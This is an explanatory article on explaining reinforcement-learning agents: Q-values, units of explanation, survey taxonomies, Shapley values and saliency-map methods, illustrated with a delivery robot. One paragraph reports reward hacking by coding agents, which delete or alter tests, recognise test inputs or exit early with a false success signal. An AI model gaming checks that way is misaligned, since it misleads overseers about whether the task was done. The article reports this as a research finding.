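# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents: actions, trajectories, skills and policy summaries as units of explanation

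## Background: how a reinforcement-learning agent decides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play board and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models that write software.

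Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents understandable to people. A trained agent produces a stream of decisions, so anyone explaining it must first choose a unit of explanation, which is how much of that stream to explain at once. The unit might be one action, a stretch of a single run, a skill (a reusable stretch of behaviour, formalised as an option) or the agent's whole way of behaving. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them.

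### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will. This usually includes even a robot's own motors and sensors, as well as the calculation of the reward.

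"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Two moments that look the same to a bystander can therefore be different states, for example because the battery level or the contents of a box differ. An agent that acts differently in them is not being erratic.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. It can specify a single action for each state or give each possible action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and nobody can work out the rule by reading the network's weights. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. An episode is a complete trajectory from a starting state to a final one, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze.

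### Return and Q-values

An agent is trained to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Designers often discount this sum by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

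The quantity that matters most for explaining single decisions is the Q-value: the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. For a policy π, a state s and an action a,

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that chance might do, given that π chooses every action after the first. Two features of the formula are easy to miss. A Q-value is an average, so no single run need ever produce it. And it depends on what the agent would do afterwards, so the same first action can have a high Q-value under a competent policy and a low one under a clumsy policy.

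Not every agent learns Q-values. Murphy's overview sorts the common algorithms by what they learn. Q-learning and SARSA learn estimates of Q, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. REINFORCE learns only a policy. Others, such as soft actor-critic, learn both. For an agent that learned only a policy, an analyst can still estimate Q-values by starting many runs in the same state with each action in turn and averaging the returns for each action. These estimates may be accurate, but the agent did not use them to choose its action, and anyone who quotes them in an explanation should say so.

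### A delivery robot at a junction

Suppose a robot carrying a parcel stands at a junction between two routes to the same customer. The robot receives a reward of 20 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps over a floor that is sometimes wet, with a 20% chance of one slip. If the robot slips, it loses 10 but still delivers the parcel. The long route takes 8 steps and is dry. Future rewards are not discounted.

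For the short route, Q is 20 − 4 − (0.2 × 10) = 14. For the long route, it is 20 − 8 = 12, so the robot takes the short route.

If the parcel is fragile, the penalty for a slip is 30. The short route is then worth 20 − 4 − (0.2 × 30) = 10 and the long route is still worth 12, so the robot takes the long route. It is at the same junction but in a different state, because the state includes the kind of parcel.

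| Route and parcel | Return without a slip | Return with a slip | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| Short, fragile | 16 | −14 | 10 |
| Long, either | 12 | no slip possible | 12 |

The penalty of 1 per step makes the agent prefer shorter paths, as discounting does elsewhere. Murphy describes a line of cells with a reward of 1 at one end and no penalty for moving. Without discounting, every action there has a Q-value of 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the agent can't use the Q-values to choose a direction. Adding a penalty per step or a discount factor of 0.9 restores the preference for the shorter path.

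### Why one decision is hard to judge alone

With an ordinary parcel, the short route is the right choice, but in one run out of five the robot slips and finishes with 6. An observer who sees such a run might conclude that the robot chose badly, since the long route would have brought 12. With the fragile parcel, outcomes would be misleading more often. The short route is then the worse choice, yet a robot that took it would collect 16 in four runs out of five, beating the long route each time and appearing to have chosen well.

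The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the many decisions that preceded it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that credit is hard to assign because most decision problems take a long time to finish and feedback arrives late, with little to indicate which action caused it. In chess, where the natural reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, dozens of moves may pass before the agent receives a nonzero reward.

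Actions also change what the agent can do next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery that is either high or low. Searching for cans on a high battery is safe, but it may leave the battery low. Another search may then drain it completely, and the robot has to be rescued. A rescue gives a reward of −3, while each can gives 1. The immediate reward of the first search therefore does not reflect the later risk it creates.

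An action can also be optimal without making any difference. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small problem in which the first action alone settles whether the agent will get the reward. After that, every available action is optimal, so asking why the agent took one rather than another has little point. Detecting such cases requires comparing Q-values. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average value of following the policy from that state. The action gap is the difference in Q-value between the best action and another, usually the runner-up. With an ordinary parcel, the gap at the robot's junction is 14 − 12 = 2, so the choice matters. In the small problem, the gap is zero after the first step.

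Even a correct Q-value supports only a limited explanation. Pignatelli and colleagues note that Q-values record a statistical association between actions and outcomes, which is easier to learn than causal knowledge but less reliable when the environment changes. If somebody dried the floor, the short route would be worth 16, and the estimate of 14 learned on the wet floor would be out of date. That estimate also includes a 2-point allowance for slips, which a reader can see only by breaking the estimate into its parts.

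### The reward the designers wrote and the objective the agent pursues

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward the result they want rather than a particular way of achieving it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. The advice assumes that the agent will learn to maximise whatever reward it gets. That fairly describes what the algorithms aim for, but there are still two ways the agent's objective, meaning what its behaviour works towards, can differ from what the designers intended.

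The reward may be wrong, so that an agent can earn a high reward without completing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how it arises when language models learn to repair software. The reward comes from running hidden tests on the agent's finished work, but passing them is only an approximate sign that the repair is correct. Known tricks include deleting or altering the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal that reports success.

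An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Unlike agents that hack their reward, which score well on the reward as written, these agents scored badly in the new levels.

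*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later proved a general version. The proof assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the intended goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour in no more than a fraction ε of training situations, then some policy that pursues the substitute everywhere will meet this stopping criterion, because it loses at most 1 in each of those situations and so at most ε on average. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes continually shifting training towards the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return.

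A delivery robot that weighs time against slips behaves the same with ordinary parcels as one that always takes the shortest corridor. With a fragile parcel, the first robot scores 12 points and the second scores 10. If one training parcel in a hundred is fragile, the second robot loses an average of 0.02 points per delivery, which gives training very little signal for correcting it.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally do not aim at reward. In his view, reward strengthens some computations inside the agent during training, so an agent rewarded for picking up rubbish learns habits of finding and binning rubbish, not a desire for reward. A reply in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* rejects this thesis, even for the simple algorithms where it looks strongest, because training can produce a network that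 itself runs a learning process. Turner's argument seems the better default for CoinRun-like agents. But an explainer does not need to settle the general question, because on either view the designers' reward function is not enough to establish what a particular agent is pursuing, and someone has to find that out.

An agent's own value estimates are also an unreliable guide to its objective. The CoinRun agents had two trained parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to these values. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the positions the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran through in all 114 cases. An explanation based on the critic's estimates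 would therefore have presented the wall as the objective, contrary to the agent's behaviour.

### Built-in explanations and explanations made after training

*TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that balance several objectives, distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc explanation. In intrinsic explanation, designers restrict the policy to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program. In post-hoc explanation, a separate method interprets an opaque network after training. For the delivery robot, an intrinsic policy could be a single line: if the parcel is fragile, take the long route; otherwise, take the short one. The robot runs this line, so anyone who reads it knows exactly what the robot will do at the junction.

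A common post-hoc approach is to train a second, simpler policy to imitate the original. Saulières calls this a surrogate model, and counts 34 works that build one against 54 that learn a readable policy directly. Both approaches can produce a decision tree, but a surrogate is only as good as its agreement with the original, and a high rate of agreement can hide the case that matters. If one parcel in a hundred is fragile, a surrogate that always chooses "short" matches the robot's choice 99 times out of 100 but misses that the robot chooses differently for fragile parcels.

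Even a readable policy doesn't explain the agent's choices. The one-line rule gives the robot's choice for each kind of parcel, but it leaves out the wet floors, the penalty for a slip and the 2-point difference between the routes. To learn why fragile parcels go the long way, a reader still needs the rewards and the Q-values.

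## What counts as the agent's response

An image classifier gives each picture one label, and that label is usually what people want explained. An agent produces a stream of connected actions, which leaves more to choose from. A delivery robot's supervisor might ask about a single turn or about a whole delivery that went badly. The supervisor might also ask why fragile parcels go the long way, which is a question about every fragile parcel the robot will carry.

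The response is the part of the agent's behaviour that an explanation is meant to explain. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that methods designed for classifiers leave much of an agent's behaviour unexplained. Such a method can show which features of the state influenced one action, but not how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent would handle the consequences.

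### Time span, scope and explanatory material

Anyone explaining an agent has to choose a time span, a scope and explanatory material, which are easy to confuse. The time span is the number of time steps the explained behaviour covers. The scope is the range of cases the explanation covers, from one situation to the whole policy. The explanatory material is what the explainer uses to account for the response, such as state features, rewards, video clips or past data.

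Surveys often sort explanations into local and global ones. *TREX* gives the usual version, in which local techniques explain specific decisions and global methods explain the agent's overall patterns of behaviour. This merges time span with scope, although the two can vary separately:

| | One case | Many cases |
|---|---|---|
| One time step | Why did the robot take the short route on Tuesday? | How does the robot choose at this junction, whatever the parcel? |
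| Many time steps | Why did Tuesday's delivery go as it did? | How does the robot behave across all its deliveries? |

"Local" suits the top-left cell and "global" the bottom-right. Neither word fits the other two questions well, though they are just as ordinary. For example, the robot's one-line rule about fragile parcels answers the top-right question, because it covers every parcel but only one step of each delivery.

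An explainer must also choose what information to cite. To explain Tuesday's turn, it could cite the kind of parcel, the Q-values of 14 and 12, the 20% chance of a slip, or the past deliveries from which the robot learned. In each case, the response being explained is a single action. The same technique can also be used to explain either a single action or a whole policy. SHAP, for example, estimates how much each feature of an input contributes to a model's output. Saulières lists 13 works that use it to explain single actions and six that use it to describe a policy, usually by computing the contributions for every state in one or more episodes.

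### One trajectory in two roles

Suppose that on Tuesday the robot carried an ordinary parcel down the short route, slipped, and delivered it for a return of 6. The supervisor wants the whole run explained, including why the robot kept going after the slip, so the response is the trajectory. The explanation draws on the rewards and probabilities: the short route had a higher return on average, a slip happens one time in five, and after the slip the 20 points for delivery still outweighed the points lost on the few remaining steps.

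Suppose the supervisor asks only why the robot turned into the short corridor. The explainer could answer with three possible trajectories. The short route yields a return of 16 without a slip (80% probability) or 6 with one (20%), and the long route yields 12. The response is now a single action, and the trajectories explain it.

One part of Saulières's survey reviews methods that explain a sequence, and another includes five works that explain an action by the sequences it may lead to. One of these five reduces the possible futures to a best, a worst and a most probable case. For the robot's short route, the best case would be 16, the worst 6 and the most probable 16.

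The trajectories can also come from the agent's training data. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, re-examined a method that traces an agent's decisions to these recorded trajectories. The method encodes each trajectory as a list of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters. It then retrains the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out. It attributes decisions to a cluster more often when removing the cluster changes the agent's actions a lot but the overall data only a little. The method uses the recorded trajectories only as evidence and does not try to explain them.

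Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours. If one recorded delivery included recharging, crossing a wet floor and waiting for a lift, pointing to the whole recording would not tell the supervisor which part mattered. Their method finds shorter segments in the data and attributes actions to those, but the response being explained is still a single action.

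### How surveys divide the field

Saulières sorts the literature by what each method explains and how. The target can be the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that research on classifiers has shaped the field, since most methods for explaining classifiers address either one decision or the whole model. That seems plausible, because a classifier has nothing that corresponds to an episode.

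The counts add up to 279, although Saulières places only 238 papers directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Some papers appear under two targets, and others come from neighbouring fields. The search stopped at 2024.

The figure of 176 also combines several kinds of work. Only 29 of the works summarise a policy. Another 88 are on readable policies, 49 make part of the decision problem readable, such as the reward function or the description of the state, and ten offer tools for visual analysis. According to the survey's own notes, explanation was not the main purpose of roughly 30 of the 176. Work on sequences is scarce, but comparing 176 with 13 exaggerates the gap, because policy summaries outnumber works on sequences by only a little over two to one.

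This scheme has no separate target for skills. Saulières places 20 works on hierarchical agents under policies. In a typical hierarchical agent, a high-level policy picks a subtask and a low-level policy carries it out. Saulières puts readable policies under policies because their main product is a policy people can read, from which any single action can be explained. This is reasonable, but it obscures a useful size of response. The question "Why did the robot go to recharge before collecting the parcel?" concerns more than one action but less than a whole policy, and may concern only part of an episode.

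Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), whose survey shares its main title with Saulières's, divide 49 representative papers differently. Their first group, feature importance, identifies the features of a state that affect an action. The second, "learning process and MDP", covers past experiences and parts of the Markov decision process, such as rewards, that led to the current behaviour. The third describes long-term behaviour at the level of the policy. The first and third groups differ in the response, whereas the second is defined by its explanatory material. The two surveys therefore put the same methods in different places:

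| Method | Group in Milani and colleagues | Target in Saulières | Response | Explanatory material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learned as a decision tree | Feature importance | Policy | Any action, or the whole policy | Tests on features |
| Q-value split by type of reward | Learning process and MDP | Action | One action | Expected rewards |
| EDGE, which finds the time steps that mattered to a final reward | Learning process and MDP | Sequence | One episode | Time steps |

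Milani and colleagues look at the features that lead to each action in a decision tree, while Saulières looks at the policy that the whole tree represents. Both descriptions are correct, because the tree covers the agent's whole policy and each path through it explains the action at a single time step.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise the scheme of Milani and colleagues for overlapping categories. That scheme places policies written as programs under feature importance, though they also explain long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues instead divide methods by the component they explain (the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task) and list each method once, according to its primary objective. The list is tidier, but someone asking about a particular event, such as Tuesday's delivery, would have to look under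 all four headings.

Baier and colleagues include the most, naming three objects of explanation: the sequence of decisions with the factors that led to it, the algorithm inside the agent, and the environment. The first contains all three of Saulières's targets, since it covers any aspect of a decision sequence, past or future, and comparisons with other sequences. The algorithm and the environment are not responses in the sense used here. An engineer may well want to know how the robot explored during training or why its designers set a 10-point penalty for a slip, but those facts help explain the behaviour and are not part of it.

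### What an agent does, achieves and expects

Even with the time span and scope fixed, "explain this turn" is ambiguous. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three targets of explanation in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Behaviour is how the agent acts. Outcomes are the consequences of that behaviour, which they measure by expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes by the agent or an outside observer.

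They explain all three through Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features of the state. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the result changes with each, and averages a feature's effect over every possible order. What differs between the three targets is the result being divided. If the agent is in state s and only a set C of its features is known, the three quantities are:

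- for behaviour, the average probability of the action over the states the agent visits that share the known features, $\mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C]$;
- for outcomes, the expected return if the agent has to act on C alone whenever it is in s, but has full information everywhere else;
- for predictions, the average estimated return over the states that share the known features, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$.

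Their main example is a vehicle that meets two road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. It turns right at the first junction and left at the second. Every action costs 1 and reaching the destination brings 10, so the expected return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, the wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The arrow's contributions are as follows, and the distance gets the same ones:

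| | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (expected return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the two features share that rise equally. The sign does not affect the outcome there, because a left turn would have done equally well. It lowers the predicted return from 8.5, the average over both junctions, to 8. At the second junction, a vehicle that could not see the sign would take the wrong turn half the time and have an expected return of 4. Seeing the sign raises that return by 5 points, or 2.5 for each feature.

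So the question "did the first sign matter?" has three correct answers. The sign determined the turn, did not affect the return, and indicated to an observer that the destination was still some way off.

The arrow and the distance get equal credit because either feature is enough to tell the two junctions apart, even though the vehicle in the example follows only the arrows. Beechey and colleagues show that if the vehicle acted at random whenever it could not see the arrow, the arrow would get the full 0.5 for behaviour and the distance would get nothing. The numbers therefore depend on an assumption about what the agent would do when information is missing, and a reader has to know which one the explainer made.

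The same information can contribute positively to one of the three targets and negatively to another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has three attempts to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue contributes positively to the agent's next guess and to its expected return, because it narrows down the code. It contributes negatively to the predicted return, because two codes remain possible, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one. Beechey and colleagues report that earlier work with Shapley values often left its target unclear and never explained outcomes. Their own exact calculations are practical only up to Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, which has about 175,000 states.

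For the delivery robot with an ordinary parcel, the behaviour is the turn into the short corridor and the outcome is an expected return of 14. If the floor has since dried, the outcome is 16, but the learned prediction may still be 14. Strictly, only the turn is a response, because the outcome also depends on the floor and a prediction may come from an observer who has no influence on the robot. Explainers often use predictions, for example by citing 14 against 12 to account for the turn.

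### Random policies

Suppose a variant of the robot has a random policy that sends ordinary parcels by the short route 90% of the time and by the long route otherwise, and on Tuesday it happened to select the long route. Nothing in the state explains why it chose the long route rather than the short one, because in the same state it chooses the short route nine times out of ten. The Q-values don't explain the choice either, because they favour the short route.

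Beechey and colleagues explain the probability of an action, but not the random draw that selects it. This seems right, because an explainer can account for an action's 10% probability and then report that the action was drawn at random. When actions are continuous, such as the force applied to a pendulum, the probability of any exact value is generally zero. In the common case where the agent draws its action from a bell curve of fixed width, they explain the curve's mean. If the mean is 2.0 and the agent draws 2.3, they explain the 2.0.

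Chance matters more over longer time spans. Over ten junctions like this one, the probability that the robot takes the likelier route every time is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Most runs would contain at least one less likely action, and an explanation that gave a reason for every turn would include some invented reasons.

### Commands sent many times a second

"Take the short route" commits the robot to several steps. A motor command may last a fiftieth of a second, and the next command can undo it. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved what this does to Q-values. Let δt be the duration of one action and V(s) the value of following the policy from state s. Under smoothness assumptions,

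$$Q_{\delta t}(s,a) = V_{\delta t}(s) + O(\delta t)$$

where the last term shrinks at least in proportion to δt. The proof is short. During one action the agent collects a reward proportional to δt, and the state moves by a distance proportional to δt. If value changes smoothly from state to state, the value of the new state also differs from the old one by an amount of that order. In the limit, Q is the same for every action and contains no information about which is best.

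Suppose a poor command loses the robot 2 points for every second it lasts. At ten commands a second, one poor command loses 0.2 points, and at fifty it loses 0.04. An error of 0.1 in a learned Q-value could leave the commands ranked correctly in the first case but wrongly in the second. Tallec and colleagues found in experiments that standard methods based on Q-values collapsed when the time steps were small. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to agents that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. For these agents, the gaps between actions also vanish, though more slowly.

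An explainer can still say which command was better at a given instant. Tallec and colleagues divide the advantage by the duration of the action, $(Q - V)/\delta t$, and prove that this ratio converges to a limit that still depends on the action. In the example, the ratio stays at −2 points per second at any frequency. But a single command made almost no difference to the return, so someone who wants to know why the robot ended up in the wet corridor needs an explanation of a longer response, such as the whole turn.

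### Actions repeated over several frames

When agents play video games, one decision often covers several frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes frame skipping, which repeats a chosen action for a fixed number of frames, commonly four or five. The paper calls the agent's time scale "an algorithmic choice". If a viewer pauses the game on the third frame of a repeated action and asks why the agent is pressing left, the explanation must address a decision made two frames earlier, based on a different image.

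In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark built on Sonic the Hedgehog games, each frame lasts about 1/60 of a second and the agent chooses an action every four frames, or about every 1/15 of a second. With probability 0.25, the new action starts one frame late and the previous action continues for that frame. On average, one frame in sixteen therefore belongs to the previous decision. An explanation should treat the action the agent chose as the response and attribute the delay to the environment. It also helps to give the time span in seconds as well as steps, since 60 steps last about four seconds here but would last about one second if the agent chose on every frame.

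Such randomness was added because, as Machado and colleagues point out, the original Atari test environment was fully deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses. An explanation of such an agent would have to account for the memorised sequence, because the agent does not respond to the picture at all. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an action, would therefore be the wrong kind of explanation.

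### Doing nothing

Biologists have had to decide whether staying still counts as behaviour. *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* discusses a working definition by Levitis and colleagues that describes behaviour as coordinated responses and includes "actions or inactions". The case is often simpler for a reinforcement-learning agent, because its designers list the available actions. If waiting is one of them, it has a Q-value like any other action.

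Suppose the delivery robot can wait at the junction for one step. With an ordinary parcel, waiting reduces the return by 1 and the robot then takes the short route, so waiting is worth 13, compared with 14 for leaving at once and 12 for the long route. If the floor were certain to dry during that step, waiting would be worth 16 − 1 = 15 and would be the best choice, but an observer would see the robot standing at the junction for no apparent reason.

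A robot with a flat battery looks the same as one that chooses to wait, but no action would move it, so its stillness results from earlier decisions. Anyone explaining the stillness should look at when the robot last could have recharged but didn't.

Some inaction is visible only across several cases. For example, someone would have to compare a robot's deliveries of different parcels to see that it never takes the long route. The agent's response is then a pattern of choices across many deliveries, even though each choice takes one step.

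## Single actions

A robot carrying an ordinary parcel turns into the short corridor, and its supervisor asks why. An explainer can point to the state, answering that the parcel was ordinary and that the robot would have gone the long way with a fragile one. It can also point to the consequences, answering that the short route saves four steps, which outweighs the risk of a slip. Saulières calls the first approach feature importance and the second expected outcomes. The survey lists 31 works that use expected outcomes, fewer than for any other approach to explaining actions, and only four works that use both.

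### Saliency maps

The robot's state has named features, such as the kind of parcel. An agent that plays a video game may receive only pixels, so an explainer first has to find out which regions of the image the action depended on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) did this by blurring one small patch at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changed.

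Let $I_t$ be the current frame, $B_t$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to zero around it. The altered frame is

$$I'_t = M \odot B_t + (1 - M) \odot I_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without adding anything new to the picture, whereas covering it with a grey square would add edges. The saliency of the patch is

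$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the network's scores for the actions before it turns them into probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with the last one altered. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation every five pixels and coloured the frame by the results. Replacing $\pi_u$ with the agent's value estimate gives a second map, which shows the regions that affect how much reward the agent expects.

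Their best evidence comes from agents with a known flaw. They trained some agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" to each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values there. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play, but the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that relied on them. Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. From plain video, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. The study had no separate comparison group, but the experimenters knew the right answer because they had built in the flaw.

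They did not have that advantage with their Pong agent, which often won with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. They first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that just before the shot, the policy was sensitive to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a fully predictable opponent. The maps are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. A direct test would be to change how the opponent moves and see whether the shot still works.

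### Narrowing a map to the chosen action

The saliency score above adds up changes across all the actions, so it can highlight a region that has little to do with the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever move follows.

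Their method, SARFA, gives a feature a high score only if removing it hurts the chosen action in particular. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state without feature $f$. SARFA first converts the Q-values into relative preferences:

$$p = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p - p'$$

Here $b$ runs over all the actions, and $p'$ is the same fraction for the state $s'$. If removing the feature lowers every Q-value equally, $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA then leaves out $\hat a$ and measures how much the preferences among the remaining actions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The saliency is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$, which is low if either of them is low:

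$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S[f] = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the chess position, removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. Because the relative values of the other moves change, $K$ falls and the pawn gets a low score.

Suppose the delivery robot's customer were five steps further away by either route. The Q-values of both routes would drop by 5, so SARFA would give the distance a score of 0. If the parcel were fragile instead, the preference for the short route would fall from 0.88 to 0.12. There is only one other action, so $K$ is 1 and the kind of parcel scores 0.86.

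These scores depend on the scale of the rewards. If the long route were one step shorter, its Q-value would rise from 12 to 13, and the length of that route would score 0.26. Multiplying every reward by ten would cut that score to about 0.0001 without changing any of the robot's choices. Comparing SARFA scores between agents whose rewards are on different scales can therefore be misleading.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players, with one of three kinds of map or none:

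| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Drop in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The paper describes the last kind of map as marginally better than none, but its own figures show players doing far worse with it, so a bad map can evidently do harm. SARFA's success is also narrower than it looks, because each puzzle had a correct move and a map of the pieces involved in that move is a hint. The study shows that SARFA picks out pieces that matter in the position, but it did not test whether players came to understand the program or could predict its next move.

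### Stories that nobody tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, criticise how researchers use saliency maps. Among 90 papers that cited the main methods, they found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were supported by further experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

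They then tested three such explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games that let them move objects. Strong Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter in some positions and dimmer in others.

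The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was almost always salient. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The experimenters froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's performance, by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern throughout. An observer could not have told from the saliency map how much the agent depended on the score.

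In the same game, an enemy's saliency was almost unrelated to its distance from the agent over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies made no real difference. Observers had mistakenly thought that enemies grew brighter as they came closer, which would have suggested that the agent was tracking nearby threats.

The experiments covered one type of agent and two games, and they do not rule out every version of each story. For example, an agent might aim only at tunnels on one side of the screen. But the objection holds, because a saliency map shows that the network's output is sensitive to a blur in a certain place, and inferring a strategy from that requires a separate test. Even the sensitivity has limited meaning, because the game would never produce a half-blurred frame and the network never saw one in training. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses. Each hypothesis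 should name the salient object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour, so that an experimenter can test it by changing the object in the game.

### How far the same action extends

When the state consists of a few named variables, an explainer can change them directly and see which action the policy outputs. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this systematically to find the robustness region, the set of states around the original one in which the agent would take the same action. It also finds the minimal counterfactuals, the nearest states in which the agent would take a different action.

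"Nearest" requires a distance. For numerical variables, such as coordinates, they add up the differences. For categories, such as the kind of parcel, they add 1 for each that differs:

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{\text{numerical } j} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{\text{categorical } j} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart. The search starts at the original state and queries the policy at each neighbour. If the action is the same, the search adds that state to the region and goes on to its neighbours; otherwise it records a boundary and does not continue past that state. The search needs no access to the network's weights and no simplified copy of the policy, so its answers are exact for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

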